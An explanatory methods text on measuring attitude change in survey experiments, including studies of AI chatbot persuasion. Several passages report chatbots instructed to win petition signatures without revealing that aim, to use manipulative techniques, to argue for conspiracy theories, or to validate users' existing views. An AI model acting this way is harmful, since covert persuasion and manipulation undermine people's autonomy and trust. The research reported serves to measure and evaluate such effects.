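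Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, tested these worries by running each of six studies in more than one design. Asking both before and after tended to give the same results as asking only afterwards but was much more precise, and the researchers encouraged others to adopt it. By January 2025, at least 88 studies had cited their article to justify asking more than once.

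Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, then ran a much larger test. They recruited 13,163 American adults from three survey panels, who each took part in the same six classic political science experiments. They asked for an opinion only once in two of the experiments, chosen at random for each person, and twice in the other four.

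In one of the experiments, some people learned that foreign aid takes up about 1% of the federal budget. In the panel run by the company Prolific, this raised support for foreign aid by 11.1 points out of 100 among people who answered only afterwards, but by 6.8 points among those who had also answered before. The effect was smaller when people answered twice in 16 of the 18 comparisons (six experiments in three panels). On average, it was 20% smaller (95% confidence interval 11.5% to 28.5%).

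Jordan and colleagues still recommend asking first in most studies, because the gain in precision usually outweighs the bias. Asking first cut the typical standard error, a measure of how much an estimate varies by chance, by about half. In their simulations of a study of about 400 people with a true effect of 0.2 SD, asking only afterwards detected the effect 52% of the time and missed its true size by 0.079 SD on average. Asking both before and after detected it 89% of the time and missed by 0.052 SD on average, even though the estimates were systematically too small. The two designs were equally accurate at about 1,600 people, and in larger studies asking only afterwards should estimate the effect's size better. The researchers also advise caution about asking first on very sensitive topics.

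Their results also suggest a correlation of about 0.8 between the before and after answers. In the three experiments with separate treatment and comparison groups, asking first cut the standard error by 41%, which leaves 0.59² = 0.35 of the variance. Setting 1 − r² to 0.35 gives r ≈ 0.8. Those answers came minutes apart, so a researcher who waits a fortnight should plan for a lower correlation.

The revised version of their paper, *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*, reaches much the same conclusion but recommends repeated questions in "many" applications instead of the earlier version's "most". The two teams therefore disagree only slightly. Both they and Clifford and colleagues would ask beforehand in a typical study, but the later, larger test gives good reason to expect a somewhat smaller effect.

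Correcting a single study for this by dividing its result by 0.8, so that an 8-point effect becomes 10, would be a mistake, because the shrinkage ranged from 10% to 56% in the nine comparisons with separate groups. Also, none of the experiments involved a conversation. A student who spends 15 minutes defending her first answer to a chatbot may become more attached to it than someone who reads a sentence about foreign aid, which would make consistency pressure stronger.

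Consistency pressure may depend on people remembering their first answer, and many don't. In the three experiments with separate groups, 30% of people gave a different answer the second time, and half of those said their opinion had stayed about the same. The shrinkage was 54% among people who judged correctly whether and how they had changed, and only 2% among the rest. Jordan and colleagues call this difference suggestive but not conclusive, because the treatment affected who judged correctly.

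Researchers often put unrelated questions between the before and after questions to help people forget their first answer. Walter, for example, had people describe a favourite holiday after the chat. Jordan and colleagues recommend filler where there is room, but in their surveys the distance between the two questions made almost no difference. If anything, effects shrank slightly more when the questions were further apart.

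### The Solomon design and parallel questions

A researcher can also measure the distortion directly. The Solomon four-group design, one of the true experimental designs in Campbell and Stanley's handbook, randomises both the conversation and the first question. With invented averages, it might look like this:

| Group | Asked before? | Conversation? | Average final rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | 59 |
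| B | Yes | No | 51 |
| C | No | Yes | 60 |
| D | No | No | 50 |

Among people who answered beforehand, the conversation raised ratings by A − B = 8 points. Among the others, it raised them by C − D = 10 points. Asking beforehand therefore reduced the measured effect by 2 points, or a fifth. Among people who had no conversation, asking beforehand raised ratings by one point (B − D).

The Solomon design needs a very large sample to detect a small distortion from the first question. With the same number of people, an estimate of the distortion has four times the variance of an estimate of the effect, because it combines four averages from groups half as large. If the first question shrinks an effect of 0.2 SD by a fifth, the distortion is 0.04 SD, which takes another 25 times as many people to detect. The researcher therefore needs 100 times as many people as for detecting the effect itself,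 or about 78,400 if they compare only final answers. In an ordinary study, the design can detect a severe distortion but not a 20% reduction in the effect.

An easier precaution is to use parallel questions, which measure the same view through different cases, such as a lottery for rooms and a lottery for places on a popular course. Half of each group answers the room question first, and the other half answers the course question first. A student can't just repeat her earlier number, because the second question asks her to rate a different case.

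Swapping the question order for half the students cancels out any difference in difficulty between the two questions. If students rate course lotteries six points higher on average, scores will seem to rise by six points in the half who get the course question second and fall by six in the other half. If everyone answered the room question first, scores would seem to rise across the whole sample. The comparison group would still reveal the mistake, but the before-and-after averages would be misleading.

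Asking different questions before and after lowers the correlation between the answers, since two different questions never match as well as one question asked twice. If the correlation falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the sample needed to detect an effect of 0.2 SD rises from 282 to about 502. For a typical rating study, that seems like a lot of extra participants to avoid a modest distortion. Using different questions is more worthwhile when the first answer is memorable, such as a definition that the student wrote herself.

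### What the comparison group should do

The subtraction removes only what the two groups have in common, so the choice of comparison group decides what the result means.

| Comparison group | What both groups share | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| No chat | The questions | Everything about the session: using a chatbot, thinking about the topic and hearing the argument |
| Placebo conversation, a chat of similar length on an unrelated topic | The questions and the time with a chatbot | Thinking about the topic and hearing the argument |
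| Neutral conversation on the same topic | The questions, the time with a chatbot and the topic | The push towards a particular answer |
| Static text with the same content | The questions, the topic and the argument | What the back-and-forth adds |

For the Ukraine experiment, Walter wanted the comparison group to have a neutral conversation about Ukraine. He argues that if that group only waited or chatted about something unrelated, nobody could tell whether people had moderated their views because the chatbot persuaded them or because they had stopped to think about the topic.

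The reasoning is sound, but the control chatbot was not neutral. It was instructed to make people feel validated, supply facts that supported their first answer, and leave them with "stronger confidence in their chosen stance". So the 23.7 percentage points are the gap between a chatbot that pulled people towards the middle and one that encouraged them to keep their first answer. If the control chatbot stopped some people from drifting, the 9.1% is too low and the estimate of persuasion is too high.

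The instructions also make it harder to interpret a smaller finding, that people in the treatment group ended up slightly less certain of their opinion than people in the control group. The persuasive chatbot may have made people less certain, or the control group's chatbot may have made them more certain. A placebo group would have helped to separate these two effects. A more neutral chatbot would ask people to explain their view without praising or disputing it, and the researcher would read a sample of the transcripts to check that it did.

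Comparing a chatbot with static text tests whether it matters that the argument came in a conversation. In the immigration experiment, 277 people read a list of arguments, and 287 talked with a chatbot that had the same list. The two groups' final distances from the middle did not differ significantly. People enjoyed the chat more, but there is no sign that it was more persuasive. However, with groups of this size, the test could reliably detect only differences of about a quarter of a standard deviation or more.

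The content also differed somewhat. The readers saw a list of ten arguments, while the typical AI conversation used only four of them. Giving each reader the chatbot's side of another participant's conversation would be a closer match. The reader would then see the same words, but not as replies to anything they had said.

Some researchers do without a separate group and have each person go through both conditions, one after the other. In a chatbot study, half the participants would have the persuasive conversation first and the placebo second, and the other half the reverse. The weakness is that the first conversation may still be affecting people when they give their second rating. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, show what this does to the average of the two halves:

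estimate = true effect + ½ × (average left over from the placebo − average left over from the persuasive conversation)

Suppose the persuasive conversation raises ratings by 10 points, 8 of which remain after the placebo that follows it, and the placebo itself has no lasting effect. The estimate is then 10 + ½ × (0 − 8) = 6. If all 10 points remained, the estimate would be 5, so the design would miss half of the effect because the persuasion lasted.

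Researchers often test for leftover effects and use the combined estimate if they find none. Liu and Zhang advise against this because, under fairly mild conditions, that test has less power than a comparison of the first-round answers. In eight papers they analysed, the gap in leftover effects averaged 35% of the estimated effect, which was generally too small to overturn the conclusions. They therefore still endorse the design if the researcher can argue that the gap is small and reports how large it would have to be to matter. That argument is easier to make for a change in a question's wording than for a conversation meant to change someone's mind, so separate groups are usually safer for a chatbot study.

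## Making people choose between two options at the end

The invented study of 24 students ends with a forced choice, a final question that makes the participant pick one of two or more options, with no middle answer. If the students rated both definitions instead, those who agree with almost anything a researcher puts in front of them would give both high marks. This habit, known as yes-saying, can't favour either definition when a student has to pick one. Differences in scale use, including beta change, don't affect the choice either, because they would shift both ratings alike. A student also can't avoid committing herself by ticking the middle of a scale.

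Removing the middle answer also loses information. A student who doesn't care which definition she gets still has to pick one, and her tick looks the same as a convinced student's. Suppose 14 of the 24 students would rate the revision 1 point higher than their own definition on a 10-point scale, while the other 10 would rate it 6 points lower. The revision wins by 14 votes to 10, although its average rating is (10 × 6 − 14 × 1) ÷ 24 = 1.9 points below that of the students' own definitions.

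A forced choice doesn't reduce compliance either. A student can tick the revision to please the designer as easily as she can give it a polite 8 out of 10. It may even be easier, because with only two options she can probably guess which one the designer wants.

### How to run the choice

A researcher can fix several of the invented study's weaknesses with a procedure like this:

1. Have the chatbot revise each student's definition before any conversation takes place, and keep the revision back for now.
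2. Edit both texts to about the same length and style, and ask the student whether the edited version of her own definition still says what she meant.
3. Assign half the students at random to discuss the idea behind the revision with the chatbot. The others have a placebo conversation, about campus food for instance.
4. Show everyone both texts, labelled only A and B, in a random order, with the chatbot and the designer out of sight.
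5. Once they have chosen, ask how sure they are, from 0 to 100.

The chatbot writes the revision before the conversation so that the comparison group can judge the same kind of text without having discussed it. A revision that came out of the conversation would exist only for the students who took part in it.

Hiding which text came from the AI won't work perfectly, since most students will recognise their own idea even in edited wording. The researcher can ask students at the end which text they think the AI wrote, to gauge how often the hiding failed. Showing the two texts in random order is simpler and more reliable. If 10% of students tick whichever text comes first and the rest split evenly, a revision that always comes first gets 55% of the choices, and random order brings it back to 50%.

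The researcher could charge students a small amount to switch instead of asking how sure they are. Each student's own definition might go into a class handout by default, and replacing it with the revision would cost her 50p of her participation fee. Students who only slightly prefer the revision will mostly keep the money. But the price discourages everyone from switching, so the number who pay is not an estimate of how many prefer the revision. Slovic's casino experiment also showed that people can choose one bet yet put a higher price on the other. It is safer to have students choose without a price first, then add the price to measure how strong their preference is.

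### Why 50% is often the wrong baseline

Comparing the 16 choices out of 24 with the 12 expected by chance is valid only if students who never discussed the revision would split evenly. If the revision were better written, more than half of them would choose it. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, writers usually preferred the AI's text even though nobody had argued for it.

Matching length and style should help, but a researcher can't be sure that the two texts are equally attractive. The students who see the revision without discussing it supply the baseline:

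effect of the discussion = share choosing the revision after discussing it − share choosing it without discussing it

Suppose the study has 200 students. Of the 100 who discussed the revision, 67 choose it, and so do 60 of the 100 who did not. The estimated effect of the discussion is 7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −6 to 20, so the discussion may have had no effect. A researcher who compared the first group only with 50% would miss this, because the interval for that group's share runs from 58% to 76%.

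### The free-choice problem

Even with equally good options, 50% can be the wrong baseline if participants have already made a related choice. Chen and Risen discuss an example in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010). Egan, Santos and Bloom let four-year-olds choose between two of three items they had rated equally, then between the rejected item and the third. The rejected item was picked by 37% of the children, compared with 53% in a control group that was given the first item instead of choosing it. This looked like evidence that children come to dislike what they turn down.

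Suppose that a child likes the three items, A, B and C, slightly differently despite the equal ratings. There are six possible orders of preference. A child who picks A over B probably has the order ABC, ACB or CAB. B ranks above C in only one of these, so about a third of the children should pick B over C in the second choice even if their preferences never changed. The observed 37% is close to that.

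Chen and Risen applied the same reasoning to a famous design that the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced in 1956, known as the free-choice paradigm:

1. People rate a set of items.
2. They choose between two items that they rated about the same.
3. They rate all the items again.

The outcome is the spread, which is how far the chosen item's rating rises plus how far the rejected item's rating falls. Over half a century, researchers kept finding a positive spread. Many attributed it to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having turned down something good or picked something with flaws, which people relieve by deciding they like their choice more. A chatbot study can easily reproduce this design. Suppose a student rates her own definition and the revision 7 each, picks the revision, and then rates the revision 8 and her own definition 6. The researcher concludes that choosing the revision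 made her more attached to it.

The same pattern can appear when no one's preferences change. Suppose every student's true liking is 8 for one of the two definitions and 6 for the other. Half prefer the revision and half prefer their own text. Each rating is equally likely to come out one point too high or one point too low. A quarter of the students will rate both definitions 7, because the 8 came out low and the 6 came out high. The researcher wants a difficult choice, so she selects these students.

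They now choose, and 80% pick the definition they really like more. When they rate the texts again, the errors are new ones, so the average ratings return to 8 and 6. The chosen text is 2 points ahead for 80% of the students and 2 points behind for the other 20%:

average spread = 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−2) = 1.2 points

More generally, if p is the probability that a student picks the text she really likes more:

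average spread = (2p − 1) × real difference in liking

The difference already existed, but by chance the first ratings didn't show it. The researcher learned from the choices which text each student liked more, and she used this to decide which rating to count as a rise. If the students had chosen at random, p would be 0.5 and there would be no false spread.

### A flaw in the proof

Chen and Risen offered a general proof, which assumes that ratings reflect preferences with some error and that people usually choose what they prefer. Suppose people first rate item A above item B by D points. Those who then choose A should like it more, relative to B, than those who choose B, so they should also give A a larger lead in the second ratings. If A's average lead across everyone is still D, it must be more than D among those who chose A and less than D among those who chose B, which means the chosen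 item has gained on the other in both groups.

Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, found a mistake in the claim that a gap of D in the first ratings will still average D in the second. A large first gap tends to shrink because of regression to the mean. In one of their examples, people's real liking is between 1 and 3 for one item and between 2 and 4 for the other, and ratings are off by at most one point. A first gap of 5 can then occur only if someone rates the items 0 and 5 when their real liking is 1 and 4, so the second gap averages 3. They also built a model that meets all of Chen and Risen's assumptions and still produces a negative spread when the first ratings are two points apart.

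They also proved that, under mild assumptions, the false spread is always positive when the two first ratings are equal, so the example with the two 7s still holds. They agree that the paradigm is flawed, but because the bias can go either way, they think decades of positive results probably reflect some real effect of choosing. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, are more critical and want researchers to re-establish the old findings with better methods. They simulated people with fixed preferences, and the results matched the detailed predictions of dissonance theory, including a clear spread after difficult choices and almost none after easy ones.

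### Rating twice before the choice

Chen and Risen devised a control that moves the choice to the end. One group rates, chooses and rates again (rate-choose-rate), while the other rates twice and then chooses (rate-rate-choose). In the second group, the choice can't have caused any spread between the two ratings, because it came after both.

effect of choosing = spread in rate-choose-rate − spread in rate-rate-choose

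In their first experiment, 80 University of Chicago students ranked 15 art prints and chose between the prints they had put seventh and ninth. Each student made twelve choices in all and would receive only one of the chosen posters, so perhaps few of them felt any need to justify a particular choice. A second experiment with 100 students therefore promised them the print they picked. The spreads, in places up or down the ranking, were:

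| Experiment | Choice between the rankings | Choice after both rankings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (80 students) | 2.20 | 1.75 | 0.45 |
| Second (100 students) | 1.94 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The difference in the first experiment could easily be due to chance, and the difference in the second fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). About four fifths of the spread in the first experiment and half in the second appeared without any choice.

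Brehm's way of using a control group would have hidden this. Researchers often dropped everyone who chose the item they had first ranked lower, then compared the rest with a full control group. When Chen and Risen analysed their first experiment this way, they got a significant but spurious effect (p = 0.046). The equivalent in a chatbot study would be to leave out the students who kept their own definition.

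Later work suggests that choosing does change preferences somewhat. Izuma and Murayama combined four experiments that controlled for the problem and got an average effect of 0.26 SD (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.42), compared with 0.61 SD in an earlier review of 18 studies. One of the four avoided the problem by making the choice meaningless. Participants believed they were choosing between holiday destinations that flashed up for two thousandths of a second, but they had seen only strings of nonsense letters. They still rated the destinations they thought they had picked more highly afterwards. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman drew on a larger set of artefact-free studies in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* and also concluded that choice changes preferences. But *Does Choice Change Preferences?* (2021) reports a large preregistered experiment on decisions under risk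 that found no such effect. The effect is probably real but small, and it probably doesn't appear for every kind of choice.

If a researcher running a chatbot study wants both ratings and a choice, she should ask for the ratings first, so that the choice can't affect them. She should also compare whole groups as she assigned them, without sorting students by what they chose. If she sorted them, she might find that students who picked the revision had also moved towards it in their ratings, while the others had not. That pattern would appear even if the conversation had no effect, because the ratings and the choice both measure the same preference.

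### Choice blindness

Another way to separate choosing from preferring is to give people false information about what they chose. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three of the 15 pairs each person saw, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

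Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Including everyone who claimed afterwards to have noticed something raised the figure to no more than 26%. It made no difference whether the two faces looked alike. Most people explained a choice they had not made, and some cited features that only the swapped face had. For example, a man who had picked a blonde woman might say he chose her for her dark hair. Independent raters found these explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real choices. The researchers called this failure to notice the swaps "choice blindness".

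Some participants may have noticed and kept quiet out of politeness, which would make this another case of compliance. According to The Psychologist, Johansson said that interviews afterwards had ruled out that people were afraid to mention something odd.

The same thing happens with moral opinions, which are less trivial than faces. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, stopped 160 people in a park in Sweden and asked them to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some of the statements were on a paper slip attached to the first page of the questionnaire. When people turned the page, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and uncovered statements with the opposite meaning. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale now appeared to have agreed that it should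 be permitted.

The experimenter then asked participants to read out and explain three answers, two of which the trick had reversed. Participants corrected fewer than half of the reversals, and 69% accepted at least one. Three raters, who did not know the original answers, judged participants' explanations of the reversed answers. They unanimously rated 53% of participants as having argued for the opposite of their original opinion at least once. Even when people had given the strongest possible answer, a 1 or a 9, they failed to notice nearly a third of the reversals.

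### False answers that last

Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, tested whether such reversals outlast the conversation. They asked 140 people at Lund University to mark their agreement with 12 political statements on a tablet. The tablet then showed them four of their answers, two of which its software had moved to the other side of the scale. Half the participants only read out the positions shown, while the rest also gave reasons for them.

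Participants accepted 52% of the altered answers. A few minutes later they answered again on paper, and for the statements where they had accepted the alteration, 73% of the new answers were on the opposite side from the original. A week later, 41% were. For statements that the software had left alone, the figures were 11% and 12%. In a second experiment with 232 people, the figures for statements with accepted alterations were 67% after a few minutes and 47% after a week.

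Participants decided which alterations to accept, so looking only at accepted ones risks the same kind of sorting as the free-choice paradigm. People had been less sure of the answers whose alterations they accepted. But the software altered randomly chosen statements, so it is fairer to compare all altered answers, whether accepted or corrected, with untouched ones. In the first experiment, altered answers moved 13 points out of 100 further towards the false position than untouched ones did. If that shift came entirely from the 52% that people accepted, those answers would have had to move by about 25 points (13 ÷ 0.52). They moved by about 24, so sorting doesn't seem to explain the result. After a week, the difference between all altered answers and untouched ones was about 5 points in the first experiment and 7 in the second.

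Explaining the false answer may have strengthened its effect on people's views. In the researchers' combined estimates, when people accepted an alteration, their view moved by about 20 points in the first few minutes if they had only read it out and by about 30 if they had also defended it. The 10-point gap remained a week later. This comparison is less secure because people who had to explain themselves also corrected more of the alterations, so the ones they accepted may have been of a different kind. Across all altered answers, explaining added only about 3 points, which could be chance.

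Choice blindness doesn't always have a lasting effect on what people prefer. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) found that people's preferences for faces shifted immediately after a swap, but according to Strandberg and colleagues the shift was gone a week later. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) found no change in voting intentions after people's political answers were altered in Argentina, unlike an earlier Swedish study. It also found that people felt less confident about altered answers than about real ones, even when they had not noticed the alteration. A confidence rating may therefore reveal something that a spoken explanation does not.

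### What a good defence of the new choice is worth

A researcher who asks the sixteen students why they chose the revision will probably hear sensible reasons, and it is natural to take these as a sign that the chatbot changed their minds. How much they should count depends on how often students would give equally good reasons if their minds had not changed:

odds of a real change after hearing the defence = odds before × (chance of a good defence if the view changed ÷ chance of a good defence if it did not)

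Suppose that 90% of students whose view changed can defend the revision well, and so can 80% of those who picked it for its wording or out of politeness. If the researcher initially puts the chance of a real change at 50%, a good defence raises it only to 53%. These percentages are invented, but choice blindness suggests that a high share of the second group could defend the revision well. People can defend a position they rejected minutes earlier, so defending one they actually chose should be even easier.

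Students may find it harder to argue for a definition that conflicts with one they wrote themselves than for a face or a mark on a scale that they didn't choose. A researcher could test this by showing a few students the definition they rejected and presenting it as their choice. The test would need approval from an ethics committee, and the students would need a full explanation afterwards. If they defend the rejected definition as well as the other students defend their real choices, the explanations in that study are not evidence that anyone's view changed.

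Asking students for their reasons helps the researcher learn which part of the chatbot's argument they remember. But giving reasons may itself strengthen a new view, so the researcher should ask for them only after the last rating and choice, including those in any follow-up weeks later.

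## Using choices that have real consequences

Ticking the chatbot's revision or giving it a polite rating costs a student nothing. Giving away part of her fee or putting her name on a petition does cost her something, so she has a reason not to do it just to be agreeable. Researchers therefore often add a consequential choice, one that costs or commits the participant to something real. There are four common forms:

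- **Splitting a bonus.** The researcher pays everyone a little extra, and each participant decides how much of it to give to a cause.
- **Signing a real petition.** Participants give their own name to a campaign that exists outside the study.
- **Naming a price.** Participants state the most they would pay for something, and may then have to pay for it.
- **Working for a cause.** Participants do a dull task, such as clicking a button, and each click raises a few pence.

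*Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2023) lists paid choices among the remedies for demand effects, because such effects should presumably be smaller when real money is at stake. This is plausible, but how much smaller depends on the size of the stake and on how much a participant wants to please the researcher.

### Incentive compatibility

A question is incentive compatible if a participant gets the outcome she likes best by answering truthfully. "How much would you pay to have the revision in the class handout?" is not, if nobody will ever collect the money, because every answer leaves her equally well off. Economists usually fix this with a method named after Becker, DeGroot and Marschak:

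1. The student names the most she would pay, from 0 to 100p, for the revision to replace her own definition in the handout.
2. A computer draws a price at random from the same range.
3. If the price is no higher than her figure, she pays the price and gets the replacement. Otherwise she pays nothing and her own text stays.

Her figure decides whether she buys, but not what she pays, so she can't get a better deal by misstating it. Suppose the replacement is worth 30p to her, and she says 50p to please the designer. This makes no difference if the price comes out below 30p or above 50p. In between, she pays up to 20p more than the replacement is worth to her. Averaged over all possible prices, the exaggeration costs her:

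average cost = exaggeration² ÷ (2 × range of prices) = 20² ÷ 200 = 2p

A method can be incentive compatible and still give people very little reason to be honest. Here the truthful answer is the best one by only 2p, so a student who would give up 2p to avoid disappointing the designer will still exaggerate.

### Signing real petitions

For *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, researchers collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 UK adults in two experiments. The petitions were real and covered subjects such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform and the treatment of pigs. The procedure was as follows:

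1. Participants rated their support for one petition and for the organisation behind it, from 1 to 7.
2. Most of them then talked with a chatbot that had instructions to get them to sign without revealing that aim. About a fifth talked with a chatbot about a neutral topic, such as recycling. The conversations lasted about seven minutes on average.
3. Everyone rated their support again.
4. Participants said whether they wished to sign. Those who did could go to a separate website, enter their first name, last name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organisation, and click to sign.

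People could stop at any point, and the researchers counted only those who completed every step. The persuasive conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 in the second.

The first experiment also included a bonus of between 50p and £4. People who had talked about the petition gave about 8p more of it to the organisation. In a clicking task with a maximum of 100 clicks, they made 2.3 more clicks for the cause, though this result was no longer significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded. They were also 11.3 points more likely to leave the money they had raised with the organisation when they could redirect it to GiveWell, a charity evaluator. In a similar choice between charities in the second experiment, the difference was 6.1 points. Redirecting the money cost participants nothing, so this measure is closer to a forced choice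 with consequences for someone else.

These are sizeable effects on people's actual behavior. It is less clear whether they also show changed preferences, because the conversations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures.

### The gap between attitudes and actions

The first experiment tested 15 versions of the persuasive conversation, made by combining five AI models with three sets of instructions. For each version, the researchers estimated the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across these versions and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment.

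Neither figure is precise. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.47 to 0.55 with 15 conditions and −0.60 to 0.79 with eight, so both intervals include a fairly strong positive relationship. The eight strategies also differed little in how many signatures they produced, from 16.2 to 23.7 points above the control group, which makes a correlation harder to detect. Noise in the estimates of each effect also pulls the correlation towards zero. The data therefore neither establish nor rule out a link between the two kinds of effect.

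A comparison between types of instruction is more convincing because it rests on thousands of people instead of a handful of conditions. In the first experiment, chatbots told to give information about the issue raised support by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 SD for chatbots given randomly chosen persuasion instructions. But both raised signing by almost the same amount, 12 and 13 points. In the second experiment, the information strategy was among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at getting signatures. Choosing the most persuasive chatbot from attitude ratings alone would therefore have meant using the one least effective at getting people to sign.

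Further analyses suggest this happened because attitudes moved mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while signing rose mainly among people who already had. The researchers call the first effect persuasion and the second mobilisation, or getting people to act on a view they already hold. Suppose 60 out of 100 students already favour a campaign, and a conversation raises the share of them who sign from 30% to 50% without changing any student's mind. Their signatures rise from 18 to 30, which adds 12 percentage points to the signing rate of the whole group.

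Changing a person's attitude may still affect what that person does. The correlations of 0.05 and 0.18 compare versions of a conversation, not individuals. People who changed their minds might be more likely to sign even if the versions that changed the most minds did not lead to the most signatures.

### Giving money to a charity

Some of the same researchers then compared AI with professional fundraisers in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). They recruited 18 canvassers from a UK company that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children over seven years, and paid them £140 an hour, with prizes of up to £1,000 for the best. Participants had a text conversation with either a canvasser or the AI model Claude Opus 4.6, without being told which. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. All participants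 then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children.

| Conversation partner | Extra donation compared with the control group | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Professional canvasser | 6.6p | 1.5p to 11.6p |
| AI | 21.3p | 16.6p to 26.0p |

The AI's lead was 14.7p, with an interval from 11.3p to 18.1p. The share of people who gave something was 6 percentage points higher after talking with the AI than after talking with a canvasser, and those who gave also gave larger amounts.

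Politeness towards the partner probably doesn't explain the AI's lead if participants could tell which partner was human, because it should then have favoured the canvassers. Other kinds of pressure might explain it. Participants rated the AI well above the canvassers on commitment escalation, which means moving someone from agreeing with a value to promising an action. A person who has just told her partner that she wants to help children may give 50p to avoid looking inconsistent. The researchers warn that these ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced.

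AI also beat canvassers at changing attitudes in an earlier experiment in the same paper, by 5.9 points out of 100 on questions of UK policy. So the partner that was better at changing attitudes was also better at changing behavior, unlike in the petition experiments. The difference between an AI and a canvasser may be larger than the difference between two AI strategies. But the chatbots in the attitude experiment gave facts about the issue, whereas the fundraising chatbot explained what a donation would achieve, so the experiments don't test whether a single conversation would change both attitudes and behavior.

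When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect any effect of either the AI or the canvassers on donations. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain as people saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. Some of the attitude effects did last that long, but the argument can't support the donation result, because that effect was no longer detectable. The first donations may still have been sincere, since people can be moved by an appeal and forget it months later.

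### An action that depends on the rating

A choice with real consequences is most useful as a check on ratings if it can give a different result. The petition in a large Google DeepMind evaluation shows how a study can lose this advantage. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants rated their view of a public policy, an investment or a health supplement from 0 to 100. They then either talked with a chatbot that argued for one side or turned over static cards that favoured one side. Finally, they rated their view again and made two further choices.

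The researchers scored changes of view in two ways, depending on where a person started:

- **Strengthened belief**, for people who began on the side the chatbot or cards argued for, or exactly at 50. They had to move at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. Someone who started at 40 and heard arguments against the policy had to finish at 20 or lower.
- **Flipped belief**, for people who began on the other side. They had to cross 50.

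Cut-offs like these are easy to report but treat similar changes very differently. Going from 49 to 51 counts as a flip, while going from 40 to 21 does not. Researchers who use them should also report the average change.

In the policy study, participants could also sign a petition and donate part of a bonus of about £3. In the investment study, they could ask to see a financial adviser and invest a second bonus in the strategy they had chosen. In the health study, they could ask to see a health adviser and swap part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The table gives the percentage of people with each outcome, first for a chatbot instructed to use manipulative techniques and then for the cards.

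| Outcome | Policy: chatbot / cards | Investment: chatbot / cards | Health: chatbot / cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened belief | 56 / 47 | 49 / 17 | 59 / 58 |
| Flipped belief | 49 / 31 | 65 / 35 | 55 / 46 |
| Petition or adviser | 40 / 34 | 20 / 17 | 21 / 20 |
| Own money | 15 / 12 | 62 / 52 | 11 / 10 |

The chatbot usually had a larger advantage on beliefs than on actions. In the policy study, the share of people who switched sides was 18 percentage points higher with the chatbot than with the cards, but donations were less than 3 points higher, a difference that could be chance. Since the cards were also one-sided, these differences measure what the conversation added to one-sided arguments. The full effect of hearing the arguments could be larger.

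A more basic problem is that participants always saw a petition that supported the view they had just stated, and the donation went to an organisation that also supported it. Someone who resisted the chatbot could therefore sign a petition against the chatbot's position. If the 40% includes those signatures, it measures how ready people were to act on their view, whatever it was. The paper also defines the outcome as signing a petition that matches the chatbot's goal. On that definition, only people who reported agreeing with the chatbot, even falsely, would get the chance to sign the matching petition. Either way, the petition can't serve as an independent check on the rating. The investment bonus has a similar weakness, because people put it into whichever strategy they had settled on.

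Participants also had to believe that the stakes were real. Akbulut and colleagues invented the non-profits and told participants so only at the end. They stopped people from leaving the browser window to look the organisations up, but for anyone who still suspected a trick, the donation was a hypothetical question.

### When other people can see the choice

Fear of how others will react to a signature can also hide a real change of view, just as politeness can make it look as if a view has changed when it hasn't. *The Fear of Supporting Political Reform* (Paler, Marshall and Atallah, 2018) describes a petition experiment with 2,496 people in Lebanon. People wanted to abolish the country's system of sharing power between religious groups, but were less willing to say so publicly, largely because they feared sanctions from their families, communities and political leaders. Counting signatures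 there would have underestimated support for reform.

Something similar may have happened in a study of conspiracy theories by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, which included four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked with a chatbot that argued either for it ("bunking") or against it ("debunking"). In the first experiment, belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 after bunking and fell by 12.1 after debunking. Every group had a persuasive conversation, so the study is better suited to comparing the two directions than to measuring the effect of either one alone.

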